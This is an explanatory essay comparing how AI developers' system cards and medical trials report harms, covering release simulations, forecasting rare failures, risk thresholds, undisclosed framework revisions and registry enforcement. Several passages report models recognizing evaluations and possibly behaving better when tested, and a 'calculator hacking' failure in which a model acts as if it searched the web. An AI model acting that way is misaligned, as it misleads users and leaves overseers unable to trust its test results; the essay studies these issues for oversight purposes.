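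Their alternative is to simulate a model's release. They take real users' conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the same 13 cases. Because the conversations are a random sample of real ones, the failure rate is also a direct forecast of the rate in use.

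For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. The study also leaves out business customers, programmers' access to the models and conversations with file attachments, so its rates may not apply to them.

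Outsiders can try a less accurate version of this method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. About 64% of the time, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better. An independent researcher could use the same public conversations to compare models from several companies.

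### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than with real users. Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable tests are by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking whether each was a test or a real conversation. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mislabeled came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

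Recognizing a test when asked is different from recognizing one unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test samples, depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of samples from real conversations. It may also recognize some tests without writing that it has.

The resulting bias could be small or very large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies a quarter of the test runs, the developer will measure a failure rate of 0.75%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it correctly classifies all of them, the developer will measure zero. Running the test 100,000 times would then give an upper bound of 0.003%, but only for the model's behavior in tests. The bias could also go the other way, if a model takes risks in a test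 because it detects that nothing real is at stake.

To correct for this, a developer would have to estimate how much recognition changes the model's behavior. cheema wanted Anthropic to publish that estimate. The issue has become more pressing with newer models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the AI news site Transformer called the model "remarkably aware of being evaluated" and warned that it might be pretending to behave well.

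Simulating a release avoids much of the problem, because the prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in three ways, and on each measure the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even a large simulation will miss the rarest failures. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 items from real use and looked for new types of misbehavior. They calculated that they could rule out any new type that occurred in at least 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000. The rule of three would give a bound about seven times lower. Their bound is higher because they assumed their audit would reliably detect a behavior only after ten occurrences and allowed for up to ten unknown types at once. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations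 would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast such failures by measuring near misses. A model that usually refuses a dangerous request might still comply once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It varies widely between prompts, and much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest values. They found that these highest values grow fairly regularly as the number of prompts increases.

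Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The best of 10,000 prompts should then work about once in 460 tries (an exponent of about 2.7), and the best of 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, the researchers fit this trend to the ten highest values in their test set.

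Misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts for the single most effective prompt underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An estimate within a factor of ten is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release, but too rough to show that one model is twice as safe as another.

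The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Attackers who adapt after each refusal would break that assumption. Most of the experiments measured how likely the model was to write a particular harmful sentence or keyword. A developer who can read the model's probabilities can do this quickly, but outsiders would usually have to sample each prompt many times. The models tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, are now several generations old.

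*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. The method needs only a model's prompts and answers, so outsiders could use it. Suppose testers run a batch of prompts and keep the tenth that produce the worst answers. They then create variations of those prompts that do at least as badly, keep the worst tenth again, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times and a fifth of the final batch crosses their threshold for failure, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The paper reports that as few as 200 test runs can be enough for an estimate.

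Eshra and colleagues have so far tried the method only on answers that are far too long or that repeat themselves. The method requires failures that can be scored by degree, which is easy for these but would be much harder for bad advice to a suicidal user. They also generate their prompts mathematically instead of collecting them from users, and they caution that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often a failure happens in use.

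## How wording and changed criteria play down a harm

A report can include every harm, group the harms sensibly and state the right denominator, and still lead readers to think the harms don't matter. Vague wording can have this effect, for example, and so can changing what counts as a bad result after seeing the data.

### "Well tolerated"

Keller and colleagues called paroxetine "generally well tolerated" in the Study 329 article, and Merck's two Alzheimer's articles used the same words for rofecoxib. In one of the Alzheimer's trials, 5.7% of patients on rofecoxib died, compared with 2.7% of those on placebo.

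The phrase "generally well tolerated" has no fixed meaning. It can mean that few patients quit or that most side effects were mild. A 2004 extension of the CONSORT guidelines to harms gave it as an example of vague wording to avoid. A claim such as "fewer than 5% of patients stopped taking the pill because of side effects" is more useful, because readers can check whether it is true.

How much harm people will tolerate also depends on the benefit. A cancer patient may accept months of nausea that nobody would accept from a hay fever tablet. Phillips and Cornelius write that trial reports still don't give readers enough help in weighing harms against benefits. They also cite a review by Aronson and Onakpoya, in which benefits looked smaller and adverse events more frequent when research included data from clinical study reports. An author who calls a drug "well tolerated" on the basis of journal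 articles alone may therefore overestimate its benefits and underestimate its harms.

### How a trial can miss a doubled risk

Suppose the blood pressure pill doubles the risk of a heart attack, from 0.5% to 1%. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would typically record ten heart attacks on the pill and five on the placebo. If the pill had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), far above the usual cutoff of 5%. The article could truthfully report "no significant difference in heart attacks", and many readers would take this to mean that the pill is safe for the heart.

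The confidence interval gives a better idea of what the trial found. The relative risk is 2, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 5.8, so the result is compatible with anything from about 30% fewer heart attacks to almost six times as many. If the true relative risk is 2, giving the pill to a million people would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks.

With 1,000 people per group, this trial had at best about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, the company would have needed about 4,700 people per group. Companies usually choose a trial's size to detect the drug's benefit, which tends to require far fewer people than detecting a rare harm.

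The choice of what to count can also determine whether a result is statistically significant. Merck attributed the excess deaths in its one-year Alzheimer's trial to chance. It reported 14 deaths on rofecoxib and eight on placebo to the FDA. If the drug had no effect, the probability of a gap that large would be about 0.28 by Fisher's test. Merck's own statistician had earlier counted 13 deaths on rofecoxib and three on placebo, for which the probability is about 0.02.

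Significance tests can also produce false alarms. If researchers test 60 kinds of side effect for a harmless drug, about three will look significant by chance. Phillips and colleagues therefore warn against using confidence intervals as a substitute for such tests, and treat an interval that excludes "no effect" as a signal to look more closely. A stricter cutoff would produce fewer false alarms but make the doubled heart attack risk even easier to miss.

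The worst option is to report only the significant differences. Riveros and colleagues found that 29 of 202 articles did this. The heart attacks in the example would then usually not appear in the article.

### Deciding whether the drug was to blame

Investigators often record whether they think the drug caused each event. Phillips and colleagues quote a definition under which an event counts as an adverse drug reaction if there is "at least a reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. An article can then report all the events but state that few were related to treatment.

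In Study 329, eleven of the 93 patients on paroxetine had a serious adverse event, compared with two of the 87 on placebo. According to the 2001 article, the treating investigators thought the drug was responsible for only one of the eleven, a headache. The other ten were psychiatric events, including the five cases of "emotional lability".

The investigators may have judged each case honestly. In the heart attack example, about five of the ten people on the pill would have had a heart attack anyway, and nothing in their records shows which five. All ten had high blood pressure, so a careful doctor could find an ordinary explanation for every case. The extra risk is visible only when the two groups are compared. Doctors are also more likely to blame a drug for side effects they already know about, so their case-by-case judgments are a poor way to discover new ones.

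Individual judgments are more useful when an event is distinctive and its timing suggests that the drug caused it, as with a severe allergic reaction minutes after the first dose. Such a case can be convincing without any comparison. But a report that gives the investigators' opinions should also give the total number of events in each group.

### Outcomes and analyses that change after the protocol

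Outcome switching means reporting outcomes other than those in the protocol without saying so. If a drug does nothing and investigators measure ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. They could then present that outcome as if it had been the purpose of the trial.

The COMPare project at the University of Oxford, led by Ben Goldacre, published results in 2019 from checking 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their protocols or registry entries. It found discrepancies that called for a letter to the journal in 58 of the trials. On average, authors had added about five outcomes per trial without declaring them. The project looked at outcomes of all kinds, so it doesn't show how often investigators switch outcomes that measure harm.

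Switching the outcomes used to measure a drug's benefit can also play down its harms, because readers weigh one against the other. Le Noury and colleagues found that paroxetine had no significant benefit in Study 329 on any outcome named in the protocol. A doctor who knew that would have had little reason to accept even a small increase in suicidal behavior.

Investigators can play down a harm by keeping the same outcome but changing how they analyze it. Merck had planned to analyze safety in its Alzheimer's trials by intention to treat, but its 2004 article left out deaths more than 14 days after the last dose. A change is sometimes justified, because a trial may reveal a harm nobody foresaw. Investigators should then say when they made the change and whether they had already seen the results.

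### From test results to a risk level

For the most serious risks, a system card gives a verdict as well as scores. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes how developers condense their internal evidence into a chart, score or label and then tie it to a threshold in their own policy. To judge the verdict, readers need to know which results would have changed it.

None of the three spring 2025 cards that Reed and colleagues graded made this concrete. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not say how the combined results would lead to a higher or lower risk level. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, and Reed and colleagues encouraged it to share more about them.

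Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a fairly clear line of reasoning for known biological weapons. It sets a mark for "notable" performance on each automated test:

| Test | Mark for notable performance | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
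| Designing DNA that evades screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic concluded that the model may meet its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which is the ability to give serious help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic applied the matching safeguards without waiting to be certain.

The verdict on the second threshold is harder to check. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 doesn't, citing, among other weaknesses, that it lacks new ideas and makes mistakes only an expert would catch. Outside experts had also rated the model's help from 0 to 4, and none has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Readers can therefore tell roughly what a worse result would look like, but not how many 4s would change the verdict. Mowshowitz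 accepted Anthropic's similar verdict on the newer Mythos 5.2 but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

The same card describes an exercise in which five teams used the model to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic shares its partner's view that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. But five teams were too few to establish a gap or rule one out. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three others, luck alone would produce that ranking one time in ten. Treating "no clear difference" as "no difference" here would exaggerate the model's danger.

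Risk labels can confuse readers. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had overstated the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section called it "very low". Later that summer, after security incidents, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". Someone who had read only the uncorrected summary would have seen "low" both times and missed the increase.

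Some labels are also narrower than they sound. Anthropic's figure of 43% for test awareness in Mythos 5.2 counts a transcript only if the awareness seems to affect a choice the model makes, as cheema notes. The model may have recognized many other transcripts as tests without this affecting its choices, so 43% is not the share of tests it recognized.

### When a developer blames the test

For the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic also tested whether a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, could run a campaign to influence people's opinions. The score fell within the range associated with the second tier of Anthropic's scale for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people.

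The second reason is fair, because simulated people may be easier to persuade than real ones. But it applies to every result from this test, including a low score. If Anthropic would have accepted a low score as reassuring, it should have taken the high one as a warning. If it would have discounted both, it could not have learned much about the risk from the test.

Saturation is a weaker reason to discount the result. A saturated test can't measure differences in ability beyond its top score, so a harder test is needed. Until one exists, the score is still evidence that the model can do what the test measures. To its credit, Anthropic printed the result and both objections in the executive summary, and it didn't use the objections to call the risk low.

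Google's tests have an alert threshold, set low enough to give warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level" (CCL). When a model reaches the threshold, Google makes a second judgment about whether it has also reached the CCL. According to an excerpt from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes AI companies' documents, the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but "still does not reach the levels of uplift required for the CCL". Both findings can be true, because the alert is meant to come early. But the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, had also reached the alert threshold. Once every new model does so, the verdict depends entirely on the second judgment, and the excerpt doesn't state how much uplift would be enough.

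OpenAI was more candid about GPT-6 Astra. Before releasing the model, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. It could have written that its preliminary tests had not shown a Critical capability, which would have sounded much better. OpenAI also restated the two conditions, either of which would be enough:

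- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

At launch, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the finding in words close to those of the first condition and links it to stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. The conditions still leave room for judgment, since nobody has defined how many systems are "many". But OpenAI had written them down before it reached its verdict, which was one a company would rather not announce.

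### When an estimate falls just short of a threshold

A developer can also treat an uncertain estimate as proof that a model is below a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that automate or greatly speed up research, including AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 did not cross this threshold because the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

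The evidence for the second reason is stronger. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It wrote the first draft of the summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

The first reason now looks weaker. Mowshowitz points to a separate METR report from November, which estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. He rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 stays below the threshold. An estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 doesn't show that the true figure is below 2, just as ten heart attacks against five don't show that a pill is safe. The estimate also doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold,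 particularly since its criterion requires sustained acceleration.

### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

Developers define these thresholds in safety frameworks, which also set out what they will do when a model crosses one. They occasionally revise the frameworks and usually publish some account of the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from that account alone.

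Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers, one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, who must act, what triggers it, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a bad result. Zhu classed each change as "announced" if the company's account revealed both the change and its direction, "partly announced" if the account only named the commitment or its general topic, and "silent" if it did neither.

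xAI published no account for any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions had 392 material changes.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
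| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

The accounts were silent on 30% of the changes. If partly announced changes also count as undisclosed, the figure is 64%.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to refer to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", with no number. The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, leaving only an optional clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this. Meta was more open about a change that critics were bound to dislike, stating that its response to a high-risk model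 had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Across all twelve revisions, developers altered or dropped 306 commitments. In 230 cases (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If partly announced changes count as undisclosed, developers failed to disclose 70% of these 230 changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. If only changes that were not announced at all count, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. So developers mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but less often made clear how the commitment had changed.

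The exact percentages depend on difficult judgments. Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude models, and no other person coded them independently. When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the share of silent changes fell from 53% to 30%, while the broader figure fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models agreed only moderately with the final decisions about what had been announced. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study.

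A framework, like a trial protocol, states in advance how to judge a result, and an undisclosed change to either can make a result look better than it would have under the old rules. But a protocol governs one trial, while developers expect to revise a framework as models and tests improve. Outcome switching also involves a change made after a result is known. Zhu did not examine whether developers changed a threshold after seeing a model's scores, or whether any change affected a verdict, and drew no conclusion about their motives. A company would come closest to outcome switching if it tested a model, found that it exceeded a threshold, and then raised the threshold before publishing the card.

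Anyone with both versions of a framework can find the changes, which is easier than getting a company's internal trial data. Anthropic also publishes a marked-up copy for some revisions. The copy Zhu checked marks all five material changes, while the written summaries omit one and give only the general topic of another. Anthropic published no marked-up copy for its largest revision, from 2.2 to 3.0. Its August risk report does list new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, in a section on policy changes since the previous report.

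### The case for flexible thresholds

Developers have good reason not to commit to a numerical threshold early, because the test behind it may later turn out to be poor. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. The grading can reject valid designs and pass ones that would not produce a working virus. A company that had promised to act on that score alone would be relying on bad evidence.

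Several imperfect tests can also be better than one. Suppose each of five tests flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. A developer that treats a model as dangerous when at least three tests flag it will catch 94% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 6% of safe ones.

That advantage depends on the developer sticking to its rule. If staff can dismiss any two flags by arguing that the tests were flawed, a dangerous model has to fail all five tests before anyone acts, and the developer will catch only 33% of dangerous models. This can happen even when staff are honest, because every test has flaws and people look harder for them after an unwelcome result.

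Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers would publish in advance a set of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk than they expect. Developers could still change their minds as evidence came in, but one that called a bad result inconclusive would have to explain why it had earlier said the same result would be a warning.

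## Which trial reporting rules worked, and how well

Medical journals ask authors to follow reporting checklists. US law requires many trial sponsors to fill in fixed tables on a public registry. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes full clinical study reports for some drugs. Researchers have had years to measure each rule's effects, and some worked much better than others.

### Voluntary checklists

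CONSORT is a checklist of what an article about a randomized trial should contain. Many journals ask authors to follow it, but an author who skips an item faces no consequences unless an editor or reviewer objects.

The early versions of CONSORT had little on harms, so in 2004 the group behind it published an extension with ten recommendations. Authors should define the harms they looked for, explain how they collected the information, give denominators, and report how many patients in each group quit because of side effects. CONSORT Harms 2022, a revision published in April 2023, incorporated these points into the main checklist.

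Under CONSORT 2025, the latest general version, authors should state how they defined and assessed harms and report all harms or unintended events in each group. The 2010 version covered only "important" harms, which let authors decide what was important.

In *Reporting of the harms from randomized controlled trials for psoriasis*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) scored 187 trials of psoriasis treatments on twelve core items to see how well authors follow the harms checklist. Dermatology journals published the trials between January 2020 and July 2025.

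| Item | Share of trials that reported it |
|---|---|
| Severity of adverse events | 73.8% |
| Comparison of adverse events between groups | 67.9% |
| How staff identified adverse events | 63.1% |
| Patients who quit because of adverse events | 52.9% |
| Harms named in advance in the protocol or registry | 48.1% |
| Who assessed the adverse events | 42.2% |
| Types of serious adverse event | 39.0% |
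| Adverse events of special interest | 37.4% |
| Coding dictionary, such as MedDRA | 31.6% |
| How the adverse events ended | 26.7% |
| When they began | 20.3% |
| How doctors treated them | 16.0% |

The median article covered six of the twelve items, and only three articles covered them all.

Yang and colleagues rated 26.2% of the trials as high quality, but they set the cutoff at eight items because that was the 75th percentile of their own sample. About a quarter of the trials would still have counted as high quality if every article had covered half as many items.

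They also compared the 97 trials published before 2023 with the 90 published later, to see whether the revised checklist had helped. No item improved significantly, and the share of articles that reported who had assessed the adverse events fell by 19 percentage points. That fall may be a fluke, since there is about a 9% chance that at least one of twelve unrelated items would change that much by luck.

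The comparison is a weak test of the revision. With so few trials, it could reliably detect only changes of around 20 percentage points or more. Some articles in the later group were published before the revised checklist, and many of the other trials had probably finished collecting data by the time it came out. But the original harms checklist was 15 years old when the first of these trials was published, so authors had had plenty of time to learn it.

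Articles covered about 2.7 more of the twelve items for every ten-point increase in their journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the journal. Yang and colleagues suggest that stricter editing and peer review explain this, and they want journals to require the checklist and check articles against it. The pattern may also arise because better-run trials end up in better-known journals.

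The sample could make psoriasis research look worse than it is. It leaves out general medical journals, which publish many of the largest drug trials, and the team dropped 151 of 379 candidate articles because it couldn't get the full text.

The reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied to system cards is voluntary too. If AI developers treat it as trial authors have treated CONSORT, publishing it will change little until someone checks system cards against it before release.

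### Fixed tables on a public registry

A 2007 law requires sponsors of many US trials to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of the trial's completion. It covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, except the earliest and smallest studies. A rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified and expanded what sponsors must submit.

To report harms, the sponsor fills in tables of deaths from any cause, serious adverse events, and other adverse events that affected more than 5% of patients in any group. Each row gives the number of people affected and the number at risk. The entry for the invented trial of the blood pressure pill might look like this.

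| Event | Pill: affected / at risk | Placebo: affected / at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths from any cause** | 6 / 1,000 | 5 / 1,000 |
| **Any serious adverse event** | 14 / 1,000 | 7 / 1,000 |
| Cardiac disorders: heart attack | 10 / 1,000 | 5 / 1,000 |
| Nervous system disorders: syncope | 3 / 1,000 | 1 / 1,000 |
| Injuries: wrist fracture | 2 / 1,000 | 1 / 1,000 |
| **Any other adverse event above 5%** | 165 / 1,000 | 120 / 1,000 |
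| Nervous system disorders: dizziness | 100 / 1,000 | 50 / 1,000 |
| Nervous system disorders: headache | 80 / 1,000 | 78 / 1,000 |

The totals count people, not events. The three rows of serious events on the pill add up to 15, but the total is 14 because the woman who fainted and broke her wrist appears in two rows.

This format prevents several problems found in journal articles. A sponsor must report a death even if the investigator blamed something other than the drug. If more than 5% of one group has an event, the sponsor must give the numbers for every group, so readers can compare them. The sponsor must also state the period covered and whether staff looked for events systematically. A company could still stop counting 14 days after the last dose, as Merck did in one of its Alzheimer's trials, but readers would see that it had.

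The main weakness is the 5% threshold, which keeps the non-serious faints out of this table and could hide a much bigger difference. If 50 of the 1,000 people on the pill and nobody on the placebo had a rash, chance could hardly explain the difference, yet the sponsor could leave the rash out because its rate is exactly 5%, not above it.

The FDA (2024) wrote to campaigners who wanted stricter enforcement that the summaries posted on the registry are only a portion of the data it reviews. It added that readers generally can't judge a product's safety from one trial's entry.

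Still, the registry fields do get sponsors to report the numbers they cover. In the study by Riveros and colleagues, registry entries gave the number of serious adverse events far more often than the matching articles did. An empty field is easier to notice than a number missing from an article.

Staff at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, also check each entry before posting it. Sponsors often need several rounds of review to meet basic standards, according to *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* by TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results. TranspariMED puts the cost of these reviews at up to $14.5 million a year.

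Reporting is much less structured in the European Union's newer registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). The law requires sponsors to upload a scientific summary and a plain-language one, and it lists what the summaries should cover. But the registry has no template for them and nobody checks their content, according to Citeline, a company that sells trial data and disclosure services.

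A 2026 preprint found that fewer than half of the trials due to report on CTIS had fully complied on time. According to Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026), some sponsors uploaded nothing. Others uploaded a summary without the number of participants or the main result, blacked out the data, or wrote that they were still analyzing it. A trial with a good scientific summary but no plain-language one also counted as a failure, so the share of trials with no usable results is lower than the share that failed.

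### Tamiflu and the full trial reports

A clinical study report can include details that a registry table leaves out, such as how doctors diagnosed an adverse event and what happened to the patient. The best-known example of outsiders learning from these reports concerns Tamiflu (oseltamivir), a flu drug that governments stockpiled in case of a pandemic. Britain alone spent more than £400 million on it.

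In 2009 a team led by Tom Jefferson was updating a review of Tamiflu for Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The earlier version had relied on an analysis, funded by the manufacturer Roche, that pooled ten trials and concluded that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions. Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese pediatrician, pointed out that journals had published only two of the ten trials, so the reviewers could not check the claim.

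Jefferson and colleagues asked Roche for the full clinical study reports on Tamiflu. They obtained some from the EMA in 2011, and Roche released its full set in 2013. Their 2014 review used 107 such reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza.

The benefits of Tamiflu were modest. Adults who took it began to feel better after 6.3 days instead of 7, and the reviewers found no significant effect on hospital admissions. Fewer patients on Tamiflu had pneumonia, but the trials had no common definition of it and mostly relied on unconfirmed reports. In the five trials that used a more detailed form to record pneumonia, the difference wasn't significant. A reader could learn this only from a document that described how staff recorded each diagnosis.

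The harms were clearer than in the articles. For every 28 adults treated with Tamiflu, about one extra person felt nauseated, and for every 22, about one extra person vomited. In trials where people took it to prevent flu, about one extra psychiatric event occurred for every 94 people. The psychiatric estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from almost no increase to an increase of nearly three percentage points.

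The FDA had received detailed trial data years earlier, and its approved label already stated that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent bacterial complications of flu. But people outside the regulatory agencies, including doctors and the officials who advised on stockpiles, lacked the full record.

Access to the data didn't settle the argument about benefits. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, funded by a grant from Roche, analyzed individual patient data from the company's adult treatment trials. Among people with test-confirmed flu, 0.6% of those on Tamiflu and 1.7% of those on placebo were hospitalized. Jefferson and colleagues had counted everyone treated for suspected flu, because doctors often prescribe the drug without a test.

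The two teams agreed closely on nausea and vomiting. Dobson and colleagues found no increase in psychiatric events, but they looked at treatment trials, while the earlier signal came from prevention trials. Because both teams had detailed data, other researchers could at least see why the two answers differed.

In 2014, the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the clinical study reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), the agency's letter to health groups, says this should help researchers reassess the data. But the policy doesn't cover trials that aren't part of an application. The agency also suspended publication in December 2018, around its move from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote. Except for COVID-19 products, it didn't resume publication until September 2023, and then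 only for new active substances.

Few people will read thousands of pages about one trial. The Tamiflu reviewers and the team that reanalyzed Study 329 each took years to get through such reports. A doctor choosing a drug needs something closer to the registry's short table, but a determined researcher can use the full report to check whether the table is wrong.

### Fines that the FDA has not imposed

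The law allows heavy penalties for sponsors that don't report results to ClinicalTrials.gov. The FDA usually starts with a letter called a Pre-Notice, which asks the sponsor to fix the problem voluntarily. If that fails, it can issue a Notice of Noncompliance. If the sponsor still hasn't complied 30 days later, the FDA can fine it up to $10,000 a day, according to FDA slides, or $3.65 million for a full year. The sponsor can also lose grant funding or face prosecution.

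Very few cases get past the first letter.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Trials covered by the FDA's reminders of March 30, 2026 | More than 3,000 |
| Pre-Notices from 2013 to April 2026 | 232 |
| Formal notices from 2021 to April 2026 | 8 |
| Fines listed as of July 7, 2026 | 0 |

The counts of Pre-Notices and formal notices come from *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), a post on a blog about FDA law. In July 2026, the column for fines in the list of formal notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page was empty for all eight cases. The FDA confirmed in its 2024 letter that it had not pursued a fine against anyone by December 2023, when the law was 16 years old.

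*FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026), published on November 25, 2026, reported that the agency had sent more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. The July list predates these letters, so it can't confirm them. A letter of either kind is still at least one step short of a fine.

The FDA gave practical reasons for its restraint. To fine a sponsor, it has to gather evidence, find witnesses and prove the violation, possibly at a hearing before an administrative law judge. The sponsor can then appeal within the government and again in federal court. Deciding whether the law covers a trial also takes time, because software can't do it reliably and staff have to read confidential documents. The agency prefers to spend its limited resources where it expects the greatest benefit to public health.

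The FDA's Pre-Notice letters seem to work. By August 2021, more than 90% of the first 57 recipients had reported the missing information, typically within about three weeks. The true effect is likely smaller than this rate suggests, because some recipients would probably have reported anyway and the FDA chooses whom to write to. The bigger limit is that the FDA sends so few letters. Campaigners asked for at least 250 a year, more than the agency had sent in a decade, and the FDA refused to commit to a number.

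Many results are still missing. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of trials past their deadline and very likely covered by the law had no results submitted. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that 36% of trials due to report had no results and that only 41% had reported on time. The lower figure for 2026 may reflect some progress, but the two counts used different methods.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold think this is true of a limited number of companies at most. In their experience, sponsors usually miss deadlines because staff leave, nobody knows whose job it is to report the results, or the original company no longer exists.

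French figures also suggest that commercial secrecy is only part of the problem. *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), an editorial in the independent drug bulletin *Prescrire*, reports that registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in France in 2021, but only 21% of public-sector trials. University hospitals usually have no share price to protect, so the low public-sector rate may partly reflect a lack of staff assigned to post results. The public hospitals of Paris now plan to post results for all the trials they fund by 2028.

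### Europe's reminders

By 2022, regulators in seven EU countries could also fine drug trial sponsors up to €250,000 for not publishing required results, according to the founder of TranspariMED (Bruckner, 2022). National authorities hold these powers, while the EMA runs the registry.

In June 2026, after the study of missing results on CTIS, 20 health groups asked the EMA to act. Its reply of July 2 describes several measures:

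- emails to sponsors about their duty to report
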